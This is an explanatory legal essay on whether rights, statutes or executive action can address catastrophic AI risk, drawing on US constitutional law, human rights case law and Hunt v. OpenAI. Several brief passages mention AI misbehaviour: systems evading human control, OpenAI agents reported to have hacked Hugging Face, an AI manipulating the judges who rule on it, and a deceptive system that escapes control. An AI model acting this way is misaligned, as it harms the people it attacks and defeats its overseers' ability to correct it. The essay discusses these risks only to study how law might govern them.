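# Rights, Statutes or Executive Action: Which Legal Instrument for Catastrophic AI Risk?

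## What are the three legal instruments, and why is catastrophic AI risk hard for each?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI kills or harms people on a very large scale, or helps someone do so. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the law professor John Bliss lists scenarios such as easier access to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and systems that surpass human intelligence and evade human control. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The legal debate centers on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and on the few, mostly American companies that build them.

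A government that wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk can recognize a fundamental right to protection, pass a statute that binds developers, or use existing executive powers. The choice matters because a rule can sound strict but impose no legal duty on developers.

### The three instruments

A fundamental right is a right in a constitution or human rights treaty that ranks above ordinary law. Creating one is slow. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress (67 senators and 290 representatives) must propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states must call a convention, and then 38 of the 50 states must ratify, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*. Removing a right by amendment takes the same majorities. Courts can add or remove a right faster, since judges can interpret existing words such as "life" or "liberty" to include a new right, and later judges can rule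 that those words never included it.

Constitutional rights mostly bind governments. Under the American state action doctrine, the Constitution restrains public authorities but not private parties, except for the Thirteenth Amendment, which outlaws slavery by anyone. According to *State Action Doctrine*, the reasoning is that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, which can then control private parties through statutes. A right to protection from AI catastrophe would therefore normally need a positive obligation, meaning a duty on the state to protect people rather than a duty not to harm them. Courts enforce such rights only when someone brings a claim, and they cannot directly enforce an aspirational right, which only states a goal.

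A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In Congress, a bill passes with a simple majority of those voting in each house, but under the Senate's filibuster rule most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. The bill becomes law if the president signs it, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. A statute can bind companies directly and impose fines, prison terms or the loss of a license for violations. Agencies and prosecutors usually enforce it, though a legislature can also let injured people sue. A later legislature can repeal the statute by the same process, and courts can strike it down if it violates the constitution. Legislatures seldom write every detail themselves. They let an agency fill in or update the rules, which is called delegation.

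Executive action covers orders, rules, agreements and purchasing decisions by a president, government or agency. The best-known American form is the executive order, which neither the Constitution nor any statute defines in general terms. According to Richards (2021), *Executive Orders*, an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or a grant of power from Congress. Even a valid order may not bind a company. The House Government Operations Committee wrote in 1957 that executive orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly." The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* reports that this description is still widely accepted.

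Officials carry out an executive order because the president is their superior, but they need a statute or a contract to enforce it against anyone outside the executive branch. Courts can review whether the president had the power to act, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on power Congress delegated. The usual threat to an order, though, is the next president. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one example. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because a company that breaks its promise to government faces no legal penalty.

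### Separation of powers

Which legal instrument a government can use depends on its separation of powers, the division of lawmaking, administration and judging among different branches. The framers of the American Constitution wanted to avoid putting these powers in the same hands, which James Madison called "the very definition of tyranny." They also designed the branches to overlap and conflict. The president can veto bills, the Senate must approve the president's nominees for executive and judicial office, courts review what the other two branches do, and Congress can remove presidents and judges by supermajority (Congressional Research Service, *Separation of Powers*, 2016). A president therefore cannot enact a new duty for AI developers alone, and Congress needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

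Most democracies instead have a parliamentary system, in which the legislature chooses the executive. The same party or coalition normally controls both, so a government that wants a testing requirement can usually get a statute through. This makes statutes and executive action less different, but the next majority can repeal the law just as easily. Some parliamentary countries do have strong constitutional courts, such as Germany's, which struck down a national climate law in 2021, partly to protect future generations.

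The European Union fits neither pattern. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers adopt them, and the Court of Justice can annul them. A regulation adopted this way directly binds companies in every member state. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal status as the founding treaties, which member states can change only unanimously.

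### What makes this risk hard for law

People who have thought hard about the probability of an AI catastrophe disagree by more than a factor of ten. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century, but warned that such figures are highly speculative. Bliss contrasts this with the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate for existential risk from all sources together, which is probably below one percent. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly." That is a broader outcome than extinction, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers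 pushing?* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax."

A legislature can act on a disputed probability because it needs votes rather than proof. Enforcing a right in court is harder, because the government can call its own experts and the judge has no record of past catastrophes to check the experts' claims against.

The claimant also has an earlier problem, because nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe. American federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute, and a small share in a danger that everyone faces is an awkward basis for it. With existential risk, the people who stand to lose most may not have been born yet, and one of Bliss's interviewees pointed out that they can't take part in the debate. A statute avoids the standing problem by giving enforcement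 to an agency, but future people can't vote for the lawmakers who would pass it. Another interviewee reported that lawmakers who hear about existential risk tend to answer that other threats are more immediate.

Legislators also tend to act after accidents, which is dangerous when the accident could be a catastrophe. Members of Congress proposed a number of AI bills in the summer of 2026, particularly after AI agents from the developer OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Responding afterward is tolerable for a break-in, but Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk," argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for events that leave no one to learn from them. The threat of lawsuits cannot deter such events as it usually would either, because damages deter a company only if victims survive to claim them and the company has the money to pay.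 The remaining option is to act in advance, which means restricting a business that may have hurt nobody, based on a forecast. If MacAskill is nearer the truth than Ord, some of those restrictions will have delayed useful products for little gain. This seems to be the hardest trade-off in the subject, and it remains whichever instrument is used.

Private companies build the models, but a fundamental right ordinarily binds the state and an executive order ordinarily binds officials. Both therefore need a further legal step before they apply to developers.

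A catastrophe that starts in one country can kill people in every country, but an American statute does little about a foreign laboratory that has no business in the United States. Bliss cites Ord's observation that the world's nearly 200 countries lack strong global institutions for regulating such risks. Opponents of domestic rules also use the limited reach of national law as an objection. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September 2026, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The objection is stronger against a halt than against a test before release, though a slow enough test would amount to a halt. The executive has an advantage in dealing with other countries because it conducts diplomacy and can start talks without waiting for a vote.

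The executive also has the advantage of speed. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that by mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor and the safety provisions were still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow," though it was fairly fast for Congress. Delegation helps because an agency can revise a technical threshold without a new act of Congress, but Congress has to pass the delegating statute first. A constitutional amendment would take longer than either a statute or executive action.

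### One rule in three versions

A single example makes the differences easier to see. Call it the testing duty: a frontier model may not be released until an independent tester finds that it does not make a catastrophe likely. As a fundamental right, it might read:

> Everyone has the right to protection by the state against catastrophe from frontier AI models, including through an independent test of each model before its release.

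A constitutional right would not, by itself, require developers to do anything when it takes effect. The legislature must first pass a law that carries out the right, or a court must order the government to act, which requires a plaintiff with standing. Drafters could make the clause bind private companies too, as the Thirteenth Amendment does. Developers would then have a duty at once, but they still would not know which models count as frontier models or who qualifies as a tester. Judges would have to decide, which would give them considerable power over private business. The Supreme Court adopted the state action doctrine partly to avoid giving judges that power.

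A section of a statute could say:

> No developer may release a frontier model until an independent tester licensed by the Secretary of Commerce certifies that the model does not make a catastrophe likely.

This one does reach the developer, but it still needs a definition of "frontier model" (laws often use the amount of training computation), a threshold for "catastrophe" in deaths or dollars, a penalty, a starting date, and an agency with the staff to license testers. The word "likely" needs the most care. It ordinarily means more probable than not, so a tester who put the chance of catastrophe at Amodei's one in four could still certify the model. Congress can settle these points itself or delegate them, but delegation takes time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one pending bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before release and so comes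 closest to the testing duty. Most measures in a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would not start for 18 months.

The executive version addresses somebody else:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall, within 90 days and as far as existing law allows, establish a process for an independent tester to examine each frontier model before release and report whether the model makes a catastrophe likely.

The duty here falls on the Secretary. A developer must cooperate only if an existing statute lets the Secretary demand access to the model or block its release, or if the developer wants a government contract that requires testing. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 made federal review voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that developers may submit models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners." That same month the administration used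 its power to compel, imposing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public access. Members of Congress questioned the legal basis, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month.

### How lawyers came to the subject

Lawyers came late to the study of existential risk. Academics centered on Oxford had worked on it for nearly two decades before students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded the Legal Priorities Project in 2020. Bliss sat in on 59 of the group's online meetings in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people in the wider field. The group took its method from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort. It chose causes by their importance, neglect and tractability, then looked for the legal strategy with the highest expected value. It wrote a research agenda in its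 first year and moved into policy advice, mainly on AI, in its second. It then hired a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to work on litigation, but they soon turned toward advising on legislation and regulation. Critics say effective altruism draws attention away from people who are suffering now, and the criticism grew louder after prosecutors charged a major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud in 2022. Bliss considers the public criticism poorly informed about what these lawyers do, but Bliss also spent years among them.

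### Where things stood in December 2026

In early December 2026 no federal statute imposed the testing duty, though three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. The White House relied on a voluntary accord that six companies had signed in September, and on December 3 it announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast." The November elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will have a majority in both houses but will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, so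 most AI bills would need some Republican support to reach a final vote. Trump, who could veto whatever passed, has opposed rules that might hold the industry back. With every member voting, overriding his veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Proposing a constitutional amendment would take just as many, and 38 states would then have to ratify it.

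## What would a right to protection from catastrophic AI risk require?

In 2021 the heads of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called for an AI bill of rights. Their suggestions included a right to know when AI influences a decision about your civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias, freedom from pervasive surveillance, and recourse when an algorithm harms you. One of their examples was mortgage software that can learn which zip codes correlate with race and poverty. The suggestions all concerned harm to individuals from the kinds of system already in use, and none dealt with catastrophe.

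*The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the blog Ordinary Events, proposes a draft right to fill this gap. The draft never had any official status, but it is useful because it shows how hard it is to turn "protect us from catastrophe" into wording that binds someone.

### A right to a long-term future

The draft begins, "We have the right to a long-term future of human flourishing." Securing that future means avoiding catastrophic outcomes from transformative AI, which is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Three clauses follow:

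1. *Research.* A consensus of leading AI safety researchers, working with US regulators, will develop a robust understanding of the alignment problem (how to make an AI system act in line with what people want), a model of an aligned transformative system, and an outline of failsafe modes for all such systems.
2. *Compliance.* Developers will ensure that the systems they build match the researchers' model.
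3. *Audit.* Outside researchers and US regulators will audit each system thoroughly before anyone puts it to use.

For a right to have legal effect, someone must hold it, someone else must owe a duty, and a court must be able to tell when that duty has been breached. The holder here is "we," which the author deliberately left vague so that readers could take it to mean present-day Americans, present and future Americans, or present and future humans. That vagueness probably helps a manifesto win support, but a judge has to know who the claimant is. A living American can at least file a complaint, while someone else would have to file on behalf of people who will be born in 2200.

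The research clause puts its duty on a consensus, which nobody can sue because it is not a person, a company or an agency, and no individual researcher has agreed to anything. The regulators could owe a duty, but realistically only to try, since a court cannot order someone to solve a scientific problem. A breach would then be something like refusing to fund the research, rather than failing to prevent a catastrophe. It is also unclear who decides that a consensus exists. A few dissenters might be able to block it and hold up the whole industry, while officials who pick the researchers could choose ones who already agree with them.

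The compliance clause at least applies to a party that exists, but it would require developers to match a model that researchers have not yet produced. This could mean either that developers have nothing to comply with and can carry on, or that no system can comply and nobody may build one. The author takes the second, stricter reading. If researchers never solve alignment, the right implies that nobody should develop transformative AI, and if the technology arrives before the solution, developers have to delay deployment. The draft is therefore a conditional ban, and its supporters should be ready to defend a ban. As a constitutional right, it would also conflict with the state action doctrine, because it places duties on private companies.

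The audit clause comes closest to the testing duty, and it is the most workable of the three because a regulator can find out whether a developer released a system without an audit. But while a tester under the testing duty judges whether an AI model makes a catastrophe likely, the draft's auditors judge whether a system matches the researchers' model of alignment, so they can't begin until that model of alignment exists. The draft also requires the audit only before use, so a dangerous system could sit inside a laboratory for months before anyone from outside looked at it.

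### What the author doubted

The author labeled the post "Highly speculative" and listed several objections to it, most of which seem right. The draft leaves its main terms undefined, including "transformative AI," "technological frontier" and "consensus," in the hope that experts will agree on their meanings or that the terms will become clearer over time. The author was also unsure whether anyone could specify a failsafe that an AI system would not corrupt while pursuing its own goals. A developer facing a penalty needs to know beforehand what the terms mean, though a policy paper can leave them to be settled later. American courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague to follow.

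The author did not expect the Supreme Court ever to read such a right into the Constitution. Its likely use was as an aspirational right, which would signal a goal and guide policy within the executive branch. (The White House office's own project ended in a nonbinding blueprint in October 2022.)

The right would also require incentives to comply. The White House office had suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that violate the new rights, require its contractors to use technology that respects them, or adopt new laws. The author thought the purchasing measures were too weak, because the federal government and its contractors are a small part of most markets for AI, and because a company that expects enormous wealth from transformative AI can afford to lose a contract. But the author also worried that a regulator might behave like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and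 slow the technology down more than the facts justified, and that rules might push developers to avoid regulation. If AI abilities jump suddenly, the regulator may get only one chance, and would have to catch every misaligned system while letting the aligned ones through, a standard that perhaps no regulator has ever met.

The author proposed a new federal agency, which only Congress can create. The executive could instead redirect the American AI Initiative, which President Trump created by executive order in 2019 to speed up AI development. The author thought the best time to set up an agency would be five to ten years before transformative AI arrives, because an agency created decades early might drift from its mission or make counterproductive rules. At the time, the author expected transformative AI to be more than a decade away. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden,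 2025) reported that many experts believed developers were within a decade of AI that matches human abilities. If they are right, the agency is already due by the author's timing. The right depends on a statute to create the agency that would carry it out, and a Congress willing to pass that statute could write the audit into it directly.

### Using rights that people already have

Another approach is to hold AI companies responsible for violating existing rights instead of creating a new one. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose this for autonomous AI systems in civilian use in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. Their proposal covers only negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as health care,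 because the state is the natural provider and because countries disagree more about positive rights, whereas nearly every country already punishes killing and theft.

Under the proposal, states would agree on a convention that lists the protected rights, and courts or a specialized international body would interpret it. Each state would make the manufacturers and operators of AI systems accountable under its own national law, with penalties that could take a significant share of a company's profits. These penalties would give developers a reason to train their systems to predict how the court would rule on a planned action and to drop any plan it would probably condemn. Bajgar and Horenovsky count an action as respecting human rights if the chosen adjudication system would judge that it does. The AI system would therefore have to predict rulings instead of working out what humans value,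 which people disagree about. It would have plenty of material to learn from, since the European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments.

This version is much tidier than the blogger's draft because the holder is an actual person, the manufacturer or operator owes the duty, and the breach is a kind of injury that courts have dealt with for centuries. Governments could sign without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Bajgar and Horenovsky think even authoritarian governments would sign, since they don't want machines autonomously harming people in their streets either.

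The weakness of liability is that a court assigns it only after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore rely mainly on prediction, so that the system rules out harmful plans before acting on them. To illustrate, they prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with a plan to steer users toward conspiracy videos because believers are easier to predict. Its output identified the plan as a violation of freedom of thought. They note that models of the time could not do this reliably.

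Even a model with perfect knowledge of the law might not obey it. A system that gains from favorable rulings has an incentive to manipulate the judges, which Bajgar and Horenovsky call one of the main open challenges for their proposal. They suggest letting the tribunal revise its judgments later with better AI tools, so that a deceptive system always faces a more capable examiner in the future. That might deter a system that is still under someone's control, but it would do little about one that has already escaped, because nobody could enforce the revised judgment.

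Some catastrophes also involve a person who misuses AI. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the terrorist has plainly violated the right to life, but it is much less clear that the model or its developer has. A national law could extend liability to developers who failed to take precautions, although legislators would have to decide which precautions are enough. Liability gives developers a reason to test their models, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing untested ones. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect private firms to offer audits under government oversight, and more specific standards to follow once engineers know what works.

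### The argument that the duty already exists

Both proposals would have to be adopted. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that no new right or convention is necessary, because international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument combines a principle from environmental law with the right to life.

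One argument for such a right starts with the precautionary principle, under which a government should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It tells states not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Small island states had made the same argument in the climate negotiations, when the evidence that humans cause warming was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." People who worry about losing control of AI similarly argue that proof of the danger may come too late.

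The precautionary principle began in environmental law, so Druzin and colleagues have to show that it applies more widely. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, to a World Trade Organization agreement that allows provisional health measures when the science is insufficient, and to European Union courts, which apply precaution to health and consumer safety. They also cite evidence against this wider application. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law, and at least one specialist thinks it is still confined to the environment. Extending the principle to AI is therefore a reasonable legal argument, but not settled law.

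A further question is what the principle does when it applies. It comes in different strengths:

| Version | What it means | Legal support | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A state may restrict an uncertain danger | Strong. In a 2001 asbestos case, the World Trade Organization's appeal body let states rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists | A state could defend the testing duty against a trade complaint |
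| Obligation | A state must act on an uncertain danger | Moderate. In 2011 judges of the international tribunal for the sea required precautions from states that sponsor seabed activities, given "plausible indications of potential risks" | A state would have to regulate frontier models somehow |
| Reversed burden of proof | Nobody may proceed without showing that an activity is safe | Weak. The International Court of Justice declined to draw this conclusion in 2010 | No release until the developer shows that the model is safe |

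Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on an obligation to regulate AI. They find it logical to reverse the burden of proof for AI, because the developer holds most of the information about the product, but they concede that this reversal lacks enough international support.

The argument uses the right to life because human rights treaties have courts and monitoring bodies that can already hear complaints, while few courts exist specifically to enforce precaution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most countries have joined, protects the right to life in Article 6, and the European and American human rights conventions have similar articles. Each forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, which would cover an AI system that the state itself builds or uses but does not directly bind a private laboratory. The United Nations has published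 principles under which companies should respect human rights, but they create no legal obligation. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the state's positive obligation to protect people from others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, gave the fullest statement of that obligation in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. According to the Committee, states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats," including threats from private persons and companies, and a state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The duty extends to people abroad when activities within the state's territory, including those of companies, affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. So if the Committee's reading is right, the United States has a duty to people abroad, as well as to its own residents, to regulate American AI companies.

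The last step gives this duty some content, which Druzin and colleagues take from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, including *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). In July 2000 a mudslide hit Tyrnauz, a Russian town near Mount Elbrus, and killed the first applicant's husband. The Council of Europe's *In practice, the right to life includes…* notes that mudslides had been recorded in the area every year since 1937. The survivors complained that the authorities had not repaired a protective dam damaged in 1999 and had given no warning. Russia replied that the mudslide was an act of God and that nobody could have predicted its force. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life.

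The Court held that a state's primary duty is to set up a legislative and administrative framework that effectively deters threats to life from any activity, "whether public or not." For dangerous activities, the rules "must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity." The Court had developed this standard in an earlier case about a waste collection site. The Court also gives governments more leeway in handling weather hazards than dangers that people create, which helps the argument for a right to protection from AI risk.

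The full argument is that AI poses a grave but uncertain threat to life, and that the precautionary principle requires states to act despite the uncertainty. On this view, the right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies through a legal framework, and a state without one would be in breach of that obligation.

### How certain does the threat have to be?

The European Court of Human Rights has also used a stricter test, which an AI case would probably fail. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), a family argued that the police should have protected them from a man the police had reason to think dangerous. The Court asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life and failed to use their powers to prevent it. According to Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the judges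 reasoned that "not every claimed risk to life" obliges the authorities to act. The family lost on the right to life (Scots Law Wiki, *Osman v United Kingdom*).

An AI catastrophe has no identified victim, and though the risk might be real, few experts would call it immediate in the way a gunman's threat is. Druzin and colleagues reply that such a narrow test would make human rights law useless against grave and uncertain dangers, and that later decisions have moved past it. Their reply is partly an argument about what the law should be. A better reply is that the two cases concern different duties.

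*Osman* was about when the police must protect a particular person, while *Budayeva* was also about whether the state had rules and institutions in place at all. Someone who wants a law on frontier models is asking for such rules and institutions, and doesn't need to name a victim.

*Budayeva* also has limits. For natural disasters, the Court tied the duty to the imminence of a "clearly identifiable" hazard, especially a calamity that keeps recurring in one inhabited area, like the well-known mudslides in Tyrnauz. In a later Russian case, people living below a reservoir near Vladivostok sued after a flood. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012), the Court found nothing wrong with the release of the water, but faulted the authorities for letting people live in its path, leaving the channel obstructed, giving no warning and lacking a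 clear framework for assessing the reservoir's risks. The last failing is the most useful one for AI, because when experts disagree about how large a danger is, a duty to assess it is easier to defend than a duty to stop it. The comparison is limited, though, because reservoirs are familiar and engineers know what happens when one floods.

A case that Druzin and colleagues mention only in a footnote may be a closer match, because it involved a small chance of a technological disaster. In 1997 the Court ruled against people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station and objected to the renewal of its license, because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific, grave and imminent danger. The dispute was about access to a court rather than the right to life, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter.

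Other bodies have been more willing to consider future harm. In a 2022 case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future. In 2009 the European Court relied partly on precaution when it held that Romania had failed to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously, though under the right to private and family life. Climate cases have taken this reasoning furthest, but they rest on a scientific consensus that does not exist for AI risk.

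### Is the United States in breach?

The argument matters most for the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. It has accepted the procedure for complaints by other governments, so one of them could in principle bring the case.

A claimant would argue that Article 6 requires protection from reasonably foreseeable threats, and that the American government foresaw this one. The White House's 2023 plan for AI research listed, among the long-term risks, "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence," meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Officials also knew that OpenAI and others were trying to build it. Licensing and supervision are ordinary tools that any capable government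 can use. The claimant would conclude that a government fails to protect life if it knows of a deadly threat and leaves those tools unused.

The United States disputes two of the premises. It has long rejected the view that the Covenant protects people outside its territory, and it also objected to the passages on private entities when the Committee circulated a draft of its general comment. The first objection does little to weaken the argument, since a catastrophe on this scale would kill Americans too. The second is much more damaging, because private companies build the models. The Committee's reading carries weight because states gave it the job of monitoring the treaty, but it can only issue recommendations, which the United States can ignore.

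One sentence in a research plan is also not enough to show that existential risk is reasonably foreseeable, because it proves only that officials had heard of the risk. President Trump's description of the risk as a hoax doesn't prove that it is unforeseeable either. The Committee has not explained how probable a threat must be, or how many experts must believe in it, before a state has to act.

The UN Human Rights Committee says states owe only reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them. This limit answers the objection that such a duty has no end because a rich state could always prevent many more deaths around the world. But it also lets a government easily argue that a licensing system would hold back innovation too much, and a monitoring body would find it hard to prove otherwise.

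The government's best defense in late 2026 would probably be that six companies have signed its voluntary accord and agreed to hire external auditors. But Article 6 says that law shall protect the right to life, and the Committee takes this to require a legal framework, which a voluntary commitment doesn't seem to provide.

### Known hazards and disputed ones

Druzin and colleagues sort risks into those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible but cannot quantify, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the disputed group. Most of the precedents involve risks that nobody disputed, such as mudslides and reservoir floods. As evidence of expert concern, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is enough researchers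 to count as a respected minority for a government that wants to regulate, but most respondents did not endorse the claim, and the survey is old by the standards of this field.

A right to protection must require more than a risk above zero, because almost any new technology has some conceivable path to disaster. Druzin and colleagues sometimes write as if any risk above zero were enough when the potential harm is this large. The "plausible indications" that the judges required for seabed activities are a better threshold. Whether AI meets it depends on the catastrophe. The indications that loss of control could lead to extinction are mostly theoretical arguments and expert judgment, whereas the mechanism of a huge cyberattack is familiar, and the Committee already lists massive cyberattacks among the disasters that states should prepare for.

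The Committee also requires states to take "all necessary measures" against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including measures to keep them out of private hands. If a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, this duty gives states a reason to control the model that doesn't depend on precaution. The legal argument therefore seems strongest for catastrophes that use known weapons, and weakest for the one Druzin and colleagues wrote about.

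### The case against precaution

Some critics think precaution is the wrong approach to AI even if the law allows it. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no expert consensus that it poses an existential risk. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. Waiting is sensible if the danger grows slowly and gives warnings, but otherwise regulators may learn what they need to know too late to act on it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether society would be able to correct a mistake.

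The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more general criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the principle forbids both. A two-year delay in AI development, for example, might prevent a catastrophe or hold back a medical discovery that would have saved many lives. The right to life doesn't settle whether to delay, because people could die either way. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

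Sunstein makes an exception, however, for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. For these he accepts a large margin of safety and asks only that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it. Druzin and colleagues cite this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to claim support from their best-known critic. The principle applies only if nobody can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe. People do offer estimates, but these differ more than tenfold. Sunstein's exception covers AI if that much disagreement means the probability is unknown. But if one of the low estimates deserves more trust than the rest, ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies and McGinnis has the better argument.

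### A duty to regulate, but how?

If a court accepted every step of this argument, it would hold that the state must regulate frontier AI, but it would have to leave most of the details to the state. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that the choice of means is in principle the government's, and that a government that has failed to fulfill its duty in one way may still fulfill it in another. Druzin and colleagues say they do not consider what form the regulation should take, and they invite others to work on that question.

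The testing duty would satisfy such a ruling, but other measures might too, such as a liability law, a licensing system for large data centers, or a requirement that developers assess their own models and report the results. These differ greatly in cost and strictness. The Court's list for dangerous activities includes licensing and supervision, which suggests something like the testing duty. But a license can require a serious independent test or only a form and a fee, and the case law doesn't establish which models need a license or what chance of catastrophe is too high.

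The argument for a right to protection is more useful against a state with no binding rules on AI than against one that already has an AI law. Druzin and colleagues consider the European Union's AI Act inadequate because it does not directly confront the risk of extinction. A European government would answer that the Act is a legislative framework that bans some systems and places duties on the providers of others, and that the rest is a matter of political choice. That answer would probably succeed because the Court leaves governments so much discretion.

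## Can anyone enforce such a right in court?

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. A right to protection would give people much the same thing, but Hunt had no such right to invoke, so he relied on older state law. The judge dismissed the case that September because Hunt had not shown that he was entitled to bring it. Someone with a new constitutional right would face most of the same obstacles.

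### Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt went to court after two years of unsuccessful efforts elsewhere. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explains that he had worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and apply the precautionary principle to AI, but the bills failed early. He described the order he wanted as a pause rather than a ban. Several of his conditions were things OpenAI had once promised or recommended, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. The order would have required testing by an independent tester but left the judge to decide whether OpenAI had done enough.

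Hunt made five claims, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares
- breach of the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must conserve its natural resources
- defective design of a product
- failure to warn of a product's dangers
- negligent design

OpenAI replied that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports. The company also argued that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Judge Jill Otake did not rule on that argument because she found that Hunt lacked standing.

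Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies." The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury (causation) and that a court order would probably remedy it (redressability).

Hunt failed to show injury because the harm had to be "certainly impending." His complaint alleged that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had "the potential" to worsen inequality. Judge Otake italicized these words and found the harms too speculative. None of the passages she quoted on this point concerned human extinction, although the complaint also cited experts' warnings about extreme risks. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether a small chance of death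 would count as an injury.

The harm also had to affect Hunt personally, and he had not shown how AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy were enough under Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. Judge Otake answered that federal standing rules are stricter and that expertise does not give anyone a personal stake.

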